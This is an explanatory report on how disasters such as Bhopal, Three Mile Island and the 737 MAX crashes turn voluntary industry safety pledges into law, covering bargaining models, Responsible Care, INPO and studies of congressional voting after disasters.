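# When high-profile incidents turn voluntary industry safety commitments into binding regulation

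## What it means for a voluntary safety commitment to become law

A voluntary safety commitment is a promise by a company or an industry to take precautions that the law doesn't require. Chemical makers, oil companies, electric utilities and toy makers have made such promises, as have developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) since 2023. Many of these promises stay voluntary. Occasionally, often after an accident or a scandal, a government turns one into a legal duty, and a firm that breaks it then faces a fine, a lost licence or a court order. This report calls this change conversion. Lawmakers may copy the industry's text word for word, or keep the subject and rewrite the rest.

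### Who can enforce a promise

A pledge by a single company is the least binding arrangement. The company writes the pledge and can reword or withdraw it, and outsiders usually cannot enforce it. But a customer can sue if the pledge is part of a contract, and in the United States the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose public promises deceive consumers. The commission usually has no deception case against a company that openly drops a pledge before departing from it, because the company has not deceived anyone.

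An industry code is a form of self-regulation in which a trade association writes rules for its members and sometimes enforces them. The association can audit a member, publish the results and, as a last resort, expel it. An expelled firm loses some goodwill and the association loses a dues-paying member, but the firm can go on making the same product in the same way. The association can't discipline firms that never joined.

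Technical standards are narrower and more exact. One might specify a valve, a test method, or the minimum distance between a power line and a tree. Committees of engineers, many of them from the companies concerned, write the standards under bodies such as ASTM International, which mostly have no power to enforce them. Buyers and insurers provide some enforcement by refusing to deal with firms that fall short. A legislature or agency can also give a standard legal force, without redrafting it, by citing it in a law or regulation, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. A government inspector can then act on a breach.

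Under delegated self-certification, a company does some of the regulator's checking, but compliance isn't voluntary because the safety rules are already law. In American aviation, according to the FAA's *Delegated Organizations*, a statute lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorise qualified companies to inspect, test and issue certificates on its behalf, supervised by a team of FAA engineers and inspectors. The FAA can also take that authority back, as it did with Boeing, according to Funk (2026) in *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying its planes are airworthy*. The agency took over the final approval of each 737 MAX in 2019, after the second of two crashes, and of each 787 in 2022, over production quality. From September 2025 the FAA and Boeing did the work in alternating weeks, and in July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could do all of it again. Boeing's aircraft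 were legally required to be airworthy the whole time. So when an accident discredits a delegated check, the argument is about who should do the inspecting, because there is no voluntary commitment to turn into law.

### Statutes, regulations and emergency orders

A rule is binding if the state can punish those who break it. In the United States, a binding rule may be a statute, an agency regulation or an emergency order. Other countries have similar categories with different names.

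Congress passes a statute, normally with the president's signature, and this can take a few weeks or never happen. Only another statute can repeal it, although a court can strike it down as unconstitutional and Congress can refuse to fund it. Many safety statutes contain little technical detail and instruct an agency to supply it. Turning a voluntary commitment into law may therefore take two rounds, one in Congress and one at the agency, and the industry can argue its case in both.

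Agencies issue regulations under powers granted by statute, and a valid regulation binds a firm just as a statute does. The procedure is deliberately slow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), the agency publishes a proposal, typically gives the public at least 30 days to comment, reviews the comments, publishes a final text with its replies, and in most cases waits another 30 days before the regulation takes effect. A White House office reviews significant regulations in both proposed and final form.

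*Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined three decades of standards from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator. The standards took more than seven years on average to complete, with a range from 15 months to 19 years. OSHA is probably a slow case. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that economically significant federal rules took an average of 4.4 years when the agency began with a preliminary call for views, and about half that when it did not, according to *Public Citizen*, an article in the magazine Safety+Health.

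Courts, agencies and Congress can each remove a regulation. A court can annul it if the agency acted arbitrarily, broke procedure or exceeded its powers. The agency can rescind it, but must give good reasons for the change, and courts generally examine a rescission as closely as a new rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*. Congress can cancel a newly issued rule by a fast-track resolution under a 1996 statute, which GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act* describes. The agency may not then issue a substantially similar rule unless a later statute allows it. Congress had cancelled 43 rules by the end of April 2026, according to GAO's list, 37 of them in 2017 and 2025, each the first year of a new administration.

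An emergency order can bind companies immediately. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157 people aboard, less than five months after 189 people had died on a Lion Air MAX. Three days later the FAA grounded the type. Its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), allowed aircraft already in the air to land but not to take off again. Airlines that disobeyed could lose their operating certificates, and anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to challenge the order in court. The order would stand until the FAA decided that the emergency was over, which, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2020), took until 18 November 2020. For MAX aircraft already on the American register, the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) replaced the order with an airworthiness directive, a standing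 legal requirement to make corrections before further flight.

Not every agency can move like this. OSHA can issue emergency standards, but the required evidence is so hard to assemble that, as of a 2012 GAO review, OSHA had issued none since 1983. During the covid-19 pandemic, it issued an emergency standard on vaccination and testing, but the Supreme Court blocked it in January 2022.

### What can follow an incident

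Suppose an industry has a voluntary commitment in place and something goes badly wrong. There are four possible outcomes.

- The law adopts the industry's standard. Existing text becomes mandatory, as happened to the electricity industry's reliability standards after the 2003 blackout in North America.
- The law replaces the industry's arrangements with requirements that the state has written, and sometimes with a new regulator.
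- The industry makes a new pledge, perhaps a stricter one, and the government accepts it for the time being.
- Nothing changes, beyond public statements and perhaps an inquiry.

Real cases can mix these categories. A statute may require each firm to write its own safety plan, which the state then enforces with penalties. In *Learning from Regulatory Disasters*, the legal scholar Julia Black (2014) describes the British and Norwegian version for offshore drilling. The law sets an objective, such as a safe system of work, and the operator must give the regulator a "safety case" explaining how it will meet that objective. This approach, which Black calls management-based regulation or "enforced self-regulation", is part adoption and part replacement.

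It can also be hard to tell a new pledge from no change. *Policy Shock* (2017), a collection of studies of crises in offshore oil, nuclear power and finance, covers responses that range from tighter standards and reorganised agencies to "cosmetically masking inaction". An incident's category can depend on when it is classified, because an industry may respond to an accident with a pledge within weeks and still face a statute three years later.

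### Focusing events and policy windows

A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely reported event that draws the public and policymakers to a problem at the same time. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984. Birkland, in *After Disaster*, made it precise enough to test, using earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, take their definition from Birkland. It requires an event to be sudden and relatively rare, to do harm or reveal the possibility of it, to concentrate that harm on a place or a community, and to reach the public and policymakers "virtually simultaneously". They conclude that covid-19 does not qualify, despite the attention it got, because it was neither sudden nor confined to one place and experts had expected something like it. Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events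 because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get.

Some incidents discredit the existing rules as well as attracting attention. Black calls such an event a regulatory disaster, meaning a catastrophe caused at least partly by a failure in the design or operation of the regime meant to prevent it. Black's five cases include the Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico and the explosion at New Zealand's Pike River coal mine, both in 2010, and the 2008 rescue of the Royal Bank of Scotland. The causes Black finds include conflicting incentives, confused communication and misplaced trust. The British regulator had given the bank lighter supervision in 2006–07 as a reward for good controls and cooperation, and the rescue cost £46 billion. The term can also apply to private regimes, such as a trade association's code. If the code's weakness helped cause an accident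 it was meant to prevent, the industry will have trouble offering the same code as the remedy.

A policy window, another of Kingdon's ideas, is the limited period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a law can pass. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) explains it through three streams that are usually separate: problems that officials recognise, proposals that experts have worked out, and politics, which includes elections, lobbying and public mood. A disaster mainly affects the problem stream. If nobody has a workable draft, or the governing party is hostile, attention may fade without any law being passed. Even an issue that reaches the government's agenda may not become law, because a bill must still get past vetoes and win enough votes across the parties.

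Policymakers also respond to how people understand a hazard, not only to the hazard itself. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) give the example of tobacco, which over five decades people have seen as a source of jobs and tax revenue, as a legal product whose risks individuals may choose to take, and as an epidemic. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which single disasters tended not to open windows for policy change, while repeated experience of the same problem did. The grounding of the 737 MAX partly fits this pattern, although it was an agency's order and needed no window in Congress. The FAA acted after the second crash and gave the similarity between the two crashes as its reason.

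### Reaction, survival and effect

People who debate laws that follow disasters tend to conflate three questions: whether an incident prompted the rule, whether the rule survived, and whether it reduced harm.

A reactive rule is one that lawmakers or officials drafted after an incident, in a short time and around that incident's particular features. A lasting rule is one whose main duties are still in force, and enforced, at least five years after adoption. Slow drafting doesn't guarantee that a rule lasts. OSHA began work in the early 1990s on its rule on ergonomics, meaning injuries from lifting and repetitive work, and published it in November 2000, but Congress cancelled it the following March. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 followed the Exxon Valdez tanker spill by little more than a year and is still in force, though whether it was reactive in the strict sense is debatable. DeLeo and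 colleagues credit the spill with breaking a long deadlock in Congress, and a deadlock usually means that drafts already existed.

Whether a rule stays in force is a poor guide to whether it works. American rules for offshore drilling stayed in force for years before Deepwater Horizon, but they were detailed and old, and Black reports that they did not cover the deep-water techniques that companies had come to use. New Zealand, by contrast, replaced the special safeguards in its old mining law, which had grown out of earlier tragedies, with general objectives and too little guidance. The commission on the Pike River explosion, which killed 29 people, thought the change had left mine operators and inspectors "in limbo". The explosion can't prove that the old safeguards would have prevented it, and the country was also down to two mining inspectors. Still, the case counts against the view that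 rules made after accidents are mere panic.

Passing a law is even weaker evidence. DeLeo and colleagues point out that many post-disaster statutes do little more than send extra money to existing programmes. A quiet period afterwards is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a type of catastrophe happens at random, on average once in 20 years, the chance of none in the next five years is about 78 percent even if the new law does nothing.

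### The disasters that no law followed

Histories of safety regulation often describe a series of catastrophes, each of which led to a statute. The links are real, but the series includes only incidents that led to laws, and people use it to judge whether an incident will lead to one.

Suppose an industry has had 50 serious accidents, five of which led to a law. If it has another, the starting estimate for the chance of a new law is five in 50. Someone who studies only the five laws will find an accident behind each and may conclude that accidents produce regulation. The other 45 accidents are easy to miss because few people outside the places where they happened remember them, and disasters become famous partly because people later trace laws back to them.

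Research on focusing events suggests that the missing group, incidents that did not lead to regulation, is large. DeLeo and colleagues write that many disasters fail to set off the mobilisation that changes an agenda. They give the example of school shootings in the United States, which repeatedly seize attention but seldom change policy, because the issue is so divisive that each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem.

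Careful case studies don't fill the gap, because their cases are also selected. Black chose five disasters partly because an independent body had investigated each at length. Such cases can help explain why regimes fail, but they can't show how often failure leads to reform, since governments rarely commission long inquiries into events they mean to ignore. To estimate that rate, researchers would need to compile a list of incidents without regard to what came afterwards, then check whether each was followed by a law within a fixed number of years.

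## Why companies offer commitments, and how an incident changes the bargain

An accident can change what companies promise long before any law passes, and even if none ever does. Companies make voluntary commitments for several reasons. Lyon, in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, mentions that pollution may be a symptom of inefficiency, in which case a cleaner plant is also cheaper to run. Another common explanation is that commitments earn goodwill from customers and employees, although a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2019) cites evidence that consumers look mainly at price. Companies also fear legislation, and a voluntary commitment may cost them less than the law it prevents. This motive matters most to how voluntary commitments become binding regulation.

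### What a company will pay to avoid a law

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, turned this motive into a model of bargaining between a regulator and a polluter. The firm takes part because of what their 1997 working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, calls a legislative threat. This is the chance, as companies see it, that the government will impose a law if their voluntary measures don't satisfy it. A firm that agrees to voluntary measures pays for them with certainty. A firm that refuses may pay nothing, or may have to pay for everything the law requires. If it cares only about its average cost, it will accept any voluntary measures that satisfy

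cost of the voluntary measures ≤ chance of a law × cost of complying with the law.

Suppose a law would cost a firm $100 million, and the firm thinks the law has a 10 percent chance of passing. The firm will spend up to $10 million to avoid it. If a serious accident raises the chance to 60 percent, the firm will spend up to $60 million, even if it is no more public-spirited than before and the proposed law hasn't changed.

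The firm will spend no more on a pledge than the law's expected cost to it, and it may be able to spend less. The regulator also has a minimum, because it can refuse a pledge and hope for the law. Suppose the law would cost the firm $100 million and produce 80 units of safety, while the firm, free to choose its own methods, could produce each unit for $1 million. (Advocates of voluntary agreements often argue that flexibility makes them cheaper.) If the law has a 10 percent chance of passing, a regulator that cares only about safety can expect 8 units from waiting, so it will accept a pledge of 8 or more, and the firm will offer up to 10. If an accident raises the chance to 60 percent, the regulator needs at least 48 units and the firm will offer up to 60. Where they settle depends on their relative bargaining power. Either way, the accident produces a much stronger pledge, though one still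 weaker than the law, because the regulator trades a chance of 80 units for a smaller number it can have now.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, reach a similar result with a model that involves no negotiation. People who want a law have to bear the cost of organising for it, and companies can discourage them by acting first. If a law would be worth 50 to its supporters and a successful campaign would cost them 20, they have good reason to campaign. But if companies voluntarily provide a little more than 30 of the 50, a law would add less than 20, and the campaign is no longer worth its cost. A disaster probably lowers that cost, since reporters and legislators are already paying attention. If it falls to 5, companies have to provide more than 45 to prevent a campaign.

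Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Firms cut their releases more where membership was higher. The measure is indirect, and members may also put pressure on local plants directly rather than through a legislature.

Under both models, an incident will often lead first to a stronger pledge. A government might still want a law, because the threat that produced the pledge is likely to fade along with public attention. If the chance of a law drops back to 10 percent after two years, a firm that is still spending $60 million a year on its pledge has a reason to spend less and is free to do so.

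### When a pledge is no longer enough

One problem is free riding. If a pledge prevents a law, every firm in the industry escapes the law, including firms that spent nothing on the pledge. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied an industry that must meet a collective emissions target or face a tax. They found that some firms would still have an incentive to take part, even though others would free ride.

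That result is less reassuring for safety than for pollution. Emissions add up, so extra cuts at one plant can compensate for another's pollution, but a careful plant can't compensate for an explosion at a careless one. If the firms most likely to have an accident are outside the agreement, participation can be high and the industry can still suffer the disaster the agreement was supposed to prevent.

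A history of broken promises can also prevent a deal. In the example above, the firm would offer at most 60 units of safety and the regulator needed 48. If the regulator expects the firm to deliver only 70 percent of what it promises, an offer of 60 is worth 42, and the regulator does better to wait for a law. With these figures, there is no deal whenever expected delivery falls below 80 percent, however likely the law is. This hurts honest firms too, since the regulator's doubts don't raise the most they are willing to offer. An accident at a company that had signed the pledge may therefore make a law more likely and also make the next pledge harder to believe.

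Finally, lawmakers may want a law for their own reasons, and the bargain works only if a good enough pledge removes the threat of one. After a disaster, a legislator can win votes and publicity by sponsoring a bill, but gets little credit for a promise companies made to a regulator. If a pledge would only lower the chance of a law from 60 to 40 percent, it is worth at most $20 million to the firm. If it wouldn't lower the chance at all, the firm would do better to spend its money on influencing what the bill contains.

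### Bhopal and the chemical industry's reputation

The deadliest industrial accident on record happened on 3 December 1984, when methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical used to make pesticides, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), put the death toll at 3,000 to 10,000, and other estimates are as high as 20,000.

The plant belonged to one company and was on the other side of the world from most of the American industry, but American executives saw the accident as a threat to all of them. Dave Buzelli, then a vice president of Dow Chemical, later recalled realising that "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt". Barnett and King describe the industry's reputation as a kind of commons, like a shared fishery. Outsiders can't easily tell a safe chemical plant from a dangerous one, so they judge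 the whole industry by its worst accident. Regulators may do the same. When the American government could not work out which companies had filled toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the cleanup.

Barnett and King tried to measure this shared risk. They studied 92 accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal, and tracked the share prices of other companies with chemical operations over the following five days. Before Bhopal, an average accident reduced the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent. The loss was about 1.1 percent between Bhopal and 1989, when the industry adopted a common safety programme, and negligible after that.

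Share prices reflect the profits investors expect, including the expected cost of new regulation, so the rise after Bhopal is consistent with a greater threat of legislation. It could also reflect fear of lawsuits, lost sales or higher insurance premiums. The figure for the earliest period is also unreliable, because only about 4 percent of the observations, a handful of accidents, date from before Bhopal.

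The 1989 programme was Responsible Care, which the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council) made a condition of membership. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists avoiding government intervention among the reasons the industry gave for it. The industry was also becoming less popular. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Nash, writing on the environmental codes of American trade associations, found more generally that associations impose codes in industries that the public and government regard as unsafe or untrustworthy.

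Responsible Care consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution prevention, process safety, workers' health and safety, distribution, and the handling of products by suppliers and customers. They prescribed management practices but did not set targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report, but nobody from outside had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but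 by the time of King and Lenox's study it had never done so.

Congress, meanwhile, passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, which required plants to tell local emergency services which hazardous chemicals they held. The act also required manufacturers to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals every year for a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 required plants holding large amounts of dangerous substances to plan against accidental releases, under a federal rule that successive administrations have since rewritten. The amendments also required OSHA to write a standard for preventing major chemical accidents and created an independent board to investigate them.

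The bargaining model only partly fits what happened after Bhopal. The industry did promise more after the accident than before it, and some of its work with communities near plants began soon afterwards. But the full programme came almost five years after the leak and three years after the first law, and it didn't prevent the second law in 1990. The weaknesses of the offer may help explain why. Most chemical companies didn't belong to the association, although its members produced most of the industry's output, and without outside checks, Congress had little reason to trust the programme's results. The 1990 law might have been stricter without Responsible Care. Nobody can observe that, but researchers have checked whether the programme changed what happened at the plants.

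### What Responsible Care did to pollution and accidents

King and Lenox conducted the first large study, using Toxics Release Inventory data that existed only because of the 1986 law. They followed 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's releases with the amount expected for its size and type of business. About 130 of the firms were in Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 by 1996. Because members tended to be large, they owned roughly a third of the facilities.

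King and Lenox found that companies with worse emissions for their type of business were more likely to be members. After joining, members did not improve faster than other companies, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but only non-members sped up after 1990, while members kept improving at about their earlier pace.

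The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the negative effect was no longer statistically significant, though that estimate depended only on the few companies that joined or left during the study. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully than non-members did, which would make their later progress look slower.

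A deeper difficulty is that companies chose whether to join Responsible Care. A company that was struggling to control its pollution might have joined to get help, and its poor results would then make the programme look less effective than it was. To get around this, researchers look for something that affects whether a company joins but has no direct effect on pollution at the plant they are studying. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) uses the characteristics of the company's other plants. For instance, if Dow is under pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, it has more reason to join, but that pressure shouldn't directly affect pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

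With this method, and data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent on average, relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of that decline. The exact size deserves some caution, because an earlier version of the work, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found no clear effect on average, though some of its analyses showed increases of 7 to 9 percent in air pollution per employee.

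The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, also published in 2013, covered 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms over the same years, and 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. The researchers estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69 percent. For accidents involving chemical processes or breaches of safety rules related to the codes, the estimated reduction was 5.75 per 100 plants, or 86 percent.

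These effects are very large, and there are good reasons to doubt their size. Member plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The benefit appears only after the researchers adjust for the kinds of company that joined, and the main results are significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than the usual 5 percent. The estimates also imply that without the programme member plants would have had 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants each year but 6.70 process-related accidents, which is impossible because the total includes process-related accidents. When the researchers compared members with similar non-members, the reduction was only 0.66 per 100 plants. They found no statistically significant effect on fatal accidents.

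Even so, the programme plausibly did more to prevent accidents than to reduce pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that a company gains directly from preventing accidents, through lower insurance costs and less legal liability, and can often prevent them by getting senior managers to pay attention. Responsible Care encouraged this by requiring chief executives to sign the reports and face their peers at regular meetings. Cutting pollution usually means buying equipment or redesigning a process, and many of the chemicals in the inventory were unregulated, so a company saved little by releasing less. On this view, the programme worked where companies already had a financial reason to keep their promises.

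The results also make Barnett and King's share-price findings less reassuring. Responsible Care seems to have calmed investors. After it began, accidents at member companies did less damage to share prices in the rest of the industry. Barnett and King think communication made the difference. Members had opened plants to visitors, and the association had spent millions on advertising and coordinated the response when something went wrong. Andrew King, who worked on both this study and the one that found no faster improvement in emissions, calls the programme a success "from a financial perspective" in Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*. But he worries that such programmes "may gain undue credence with stakeholders and regulators". If a pledge can reduce the threat of a law without reducing the harm, companies have less reason to spend money on reducing the harm.

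The industry eventually responded to the criticism. King describes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) how it changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside verification and set up a system for disciplining members that fell short. King also reports signs that the changes helped, such as members being more likely to have management systems that were reducing toxic waste.

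### Why the nuclear industry's programme was stronger

The American nuclear industry had its own major accident five years before Bhopal, though it did far less harm. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The same year the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its plants. A panel appointed by President Jimmy Carter had recommended such a body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), but no law required it.

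The nuclear companies' motive was much like that of the chemical companies. INPO's founding chairman said that after the accident "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee" (quoted by Barnett and King from Joseph Rees's standard history, *Hostages of Each Other*, 1994). Rees judged INPO a surprising success. INPO differed from Responsible Care in how much it could find out about a plant and in what could happen to a company that ignored it.

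INPO sends its own inspectors to nuclear plants. When 26 utilities ran the country's 66 nuclear sites, inspectors visited each site every 24 months, and an inspection took five or six weeks, according to the Oil & Gas Journal. INPO then graded each plant from 1 to 5 and recognised the best plants at an annual conference of chief executives. An executive with a bad plant had to face colleagues who knew its grade and had good reason to care, because an accident there could shut down their own plants. Executives in the chemical industry also met and put pressure on each other, but they relied mostly on members' assessments of themselves.

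INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can close them. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO normally dealt with problems itself, but by the time of King and Lenox's study it had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. A utility that joined INPO voluntarily could therefore still face a legal penalty if it ignored the inspectors. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need a credible penalty that well-informed outsiders can impose.

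Insurance added to the pressure. Devanney, a nuclear power blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Devanney traces INPO's creation to the Price-Anderson Act, a federal liability law that requires reactor owners to help pay for a serious nuclear accident at anyone's plant. So each company had a direct financial stake in how the others ran their reactors, as well as a shared reputation to protect.

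The evidence that INPO made plants safer differs from the evidence on Responsible Care because practically every nuclear operator joined at about the same time, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. The case for INPO depends on Rees's detailed history and on improvements in the industry's record, though the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. The NRC backed INPO with a threat of enforcement, which is only useful if companies expect the regulator to act on it. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an American watchdog group, complained that the NRC had not verified 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators said they had made, and that another 76 remained undone across at least 62 plants.

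After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the presidential commission on the spill considered a body similar to INPO for offshore drilling. Two INPO leaders explained their system to the commission that August, World Nuclear News reported in *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation. The Oil & Gas Journal liked the idea but listed several obstacles. The oil industry has many more companies than the nuclear industry, its rigs move around, and there may be more than one right way to drill a well. Oil companies also have trade secrets to protect, and cooperation among their executives raises antitrust concerns that are much less of a problem for regulated utilities.

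## How often an incident leads to a law

In the bargaining models, an accident leads to a stronger pledge because it raises the chance of a law. Researchers know little about how much it raises that chance. They have measured how much attention Congress gives to disasters and how its members vote afterwards, but have rarely counted how many incidents end in a law.

John Kingdon based his theory of policy windows on 247 interviews about health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. He thought a disaster seldom puts a subject on the government's agenda unless it confirms a worry people already had or comes soon after similar disasters.

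According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on *After Disaster*, Birkland's model relates congressional attention to press coverage, deaths and damage, the scope of the disaster, the number of participants in the debate, and their attitudes to existing policy. The model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes. Witnesses at hurricane hearings mostly discussed relief money, whereas those at earthquake hearings also discussed a federal programme for reducing future damage, so there was more to argue about. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, adds that most focusing events change which issues dominate a field, and that interest groups then try to widen or contain the issue.

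All of this concerns getting an issue onto the agenda, which is still some way from passing a law. The Exxon Valdez spill broke a fourteen-year deadlock, but Birkland found that Three Mile Island, whose effects were much harder to see, had less concrete results.

### Five disasters and fifteen votes

*Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts* (Kahn, 2007) tests whether disasters change how members of Congress vote. It covers five disasters that received heavy press coverage: the toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State (1978), Three Mile Island (1979), Bhopal (1984), the Chernobyl reactor accident in the Soviet Union (1986) and the Exxon Valdez (1989). Kahn took the votes from the yearly scorecard of the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that selects important votes and identifies the pro-environment side. Of 380 such votes in the House of Representatives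 between 1973 and 2002, 15 came soon after one of the disasters and dealt with the same subject.

Kahn compared each representative's votes on those 15 questions with the same person's votes on other environmental questions in the same year. Leaving out an adjustment for general ideology, the model is

chance of a pro-environment vote = representative's usual tendency + general level that year + *B* if the vote concerned a recent disaster.

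Kahn estimated *B* at −5.4 percentage points, whereas it should be positive if disasters win representatives over to regulation. On average, representatives were less likely to take the pro-environment side on the questions tied to a disaster. They were also 2.1 points more likely not to vote, compared with a normal absence rate of 9.8 percent, perhaps because some preferred to stay off the record while voters were watching.

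Responses varied widely around the average. Representatives were 15.1 points more likely to vote pro-environment on questions about Love Canal and 27 points less likely on those that followed Chernobyl. Northeasterners moved towards regulation after Love Canal and Bhopal, while southerners moved away from it after every disaster except Love Canal. On Bhopal, Democrats were 6.5 points more favourable than usual and Republicans 16.1 points less. A representative who took no corporate contributions was 5.7 points more likely to vote pro-environment after a disaster, but each extra 10 points in the corporate share of contributions reduced the likelihood by 7.5 points. "Environmental disasters polarize the Congress," Kahn said in a university press release, *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007).

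### Why laws can pass while support falls

Kahn attributes the fall in support to a change in what comes to a vote after a disaster. Committed environmentalists see an opportunity and propose ambitious measures, which moderates oppose. In the 225 votes for which Kahn could identify the sponsor, sponsors of disaster-related measures had taken the pro-environment side 72.7 percent of the time over their careers, against 56.9 percent for other sponsors. In the years with data on sponsors, the estimated fall in support was 3.3 points. Once Kahn allowed for the sponsor's record, it shrank to 0.7 points and was no longer statistically significant.

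A disaster can produce a law even as the average representative becomes less likely to vote yes. Suppose a mild bill would win 60 percent of the House, but the leadership never schedules a vote on it. After a disaster, a tougher bill reaches the floor, wins 52 percent, and becomes law with eight points less support than the mild bill would have had. The vote that created the Toxics Release Inventory was even closer, with the House adopting the amendment by 212 votes to 211 in December 1985, a year after Bhopal.

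The choice of votes also makes Congress look more hostile than it was. Fourteen of the 15 were on amendments, and the scorecard leaves out most questions on which nearly everyone agrees. For example, it omits the House's 375 to 5 vote to pass its oil spill bill in November 1989. Even among the 15, the pro-environment side won seven of the eight votes about chemicals and oil, though only one of the seven about nuclear power. The four Exxon Valdez votes had one of the largest estimated falls in support, but the pro-environment side still won three of them.

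Kahn's study can't show how often disasters lead to laws, because it covers only five disasters, all of them famous. It leaves out, for example, a 1986 chemical spill in Basel that killed huge numbers of fish in the Rhine but got little coverage. The comparison within each year would also miss a general shift in views. If the Exxon Valdez spill made representatives greener on every environmental question in 1989, the model would attribute that change to the year. The sample of 15 votes is also small, even though many representatives voted each time.

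The study is more informative about timing. Kahn counted monthly New York Times articles about the disasters and found that coverage had fallen to nothing after three years. Mentions of Three Mile Island in congressional hearings also fell, from 52 in the two-year Congress that began in 1979 to three in the one that began in 1987.

Research on natural disasters is more mixed. *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, which covers disaster declarations from 1989 to 2014, finds that members of Congress from districts hit by a hurricane were more likely to support environmental regulation the following year. The change lasted, but it came mainly from members with safe seats, long experience or strong environmental records. *The Politics of Natural Disasters* (2020), which covers senators over 44 years, finds that their support for environmental bills rose after unusual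 losses of life but not after unusual economic losses. The increase was delayed and fairly brief.

Disasters can also help the opponents of regulation by drawing attention away from Congress. Kaplan, Spenkuch and Yuan found that members of Congress become more likely to adopt their special-interest donors' positions immediately after natural disasters, according to the American Economic Association's *Under the cover of disaster* (2025). These studies are only indirect evidence about industrial accidents, because companies don't cause natural disasters.

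### How responses to crises vary

*Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), the concluding chapter of *Policy Shock*, says the book examines how regulation changes after a crisis, rather than whether it does. The contributors therefore chose crises that had typically been followed by some regulatory change. The chapter doesn't claim that crises usually have this result, and it gives American mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as possible counterexamples. It also mentions the Acid Rain Program of 1990, a major change in American environmental regulation that no crisis preceded.

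Their main conclusion is that different crises lead to different kinds of change. *Recalibrating Risk* (Wiener 2014), a presentation on the project, lists some of these changes. A government can replace officials, require more disclosure, raise penalties, pay for research or give more work to private bodies such as insurers. Some of these need no statute, so a count of statutes will miss them.

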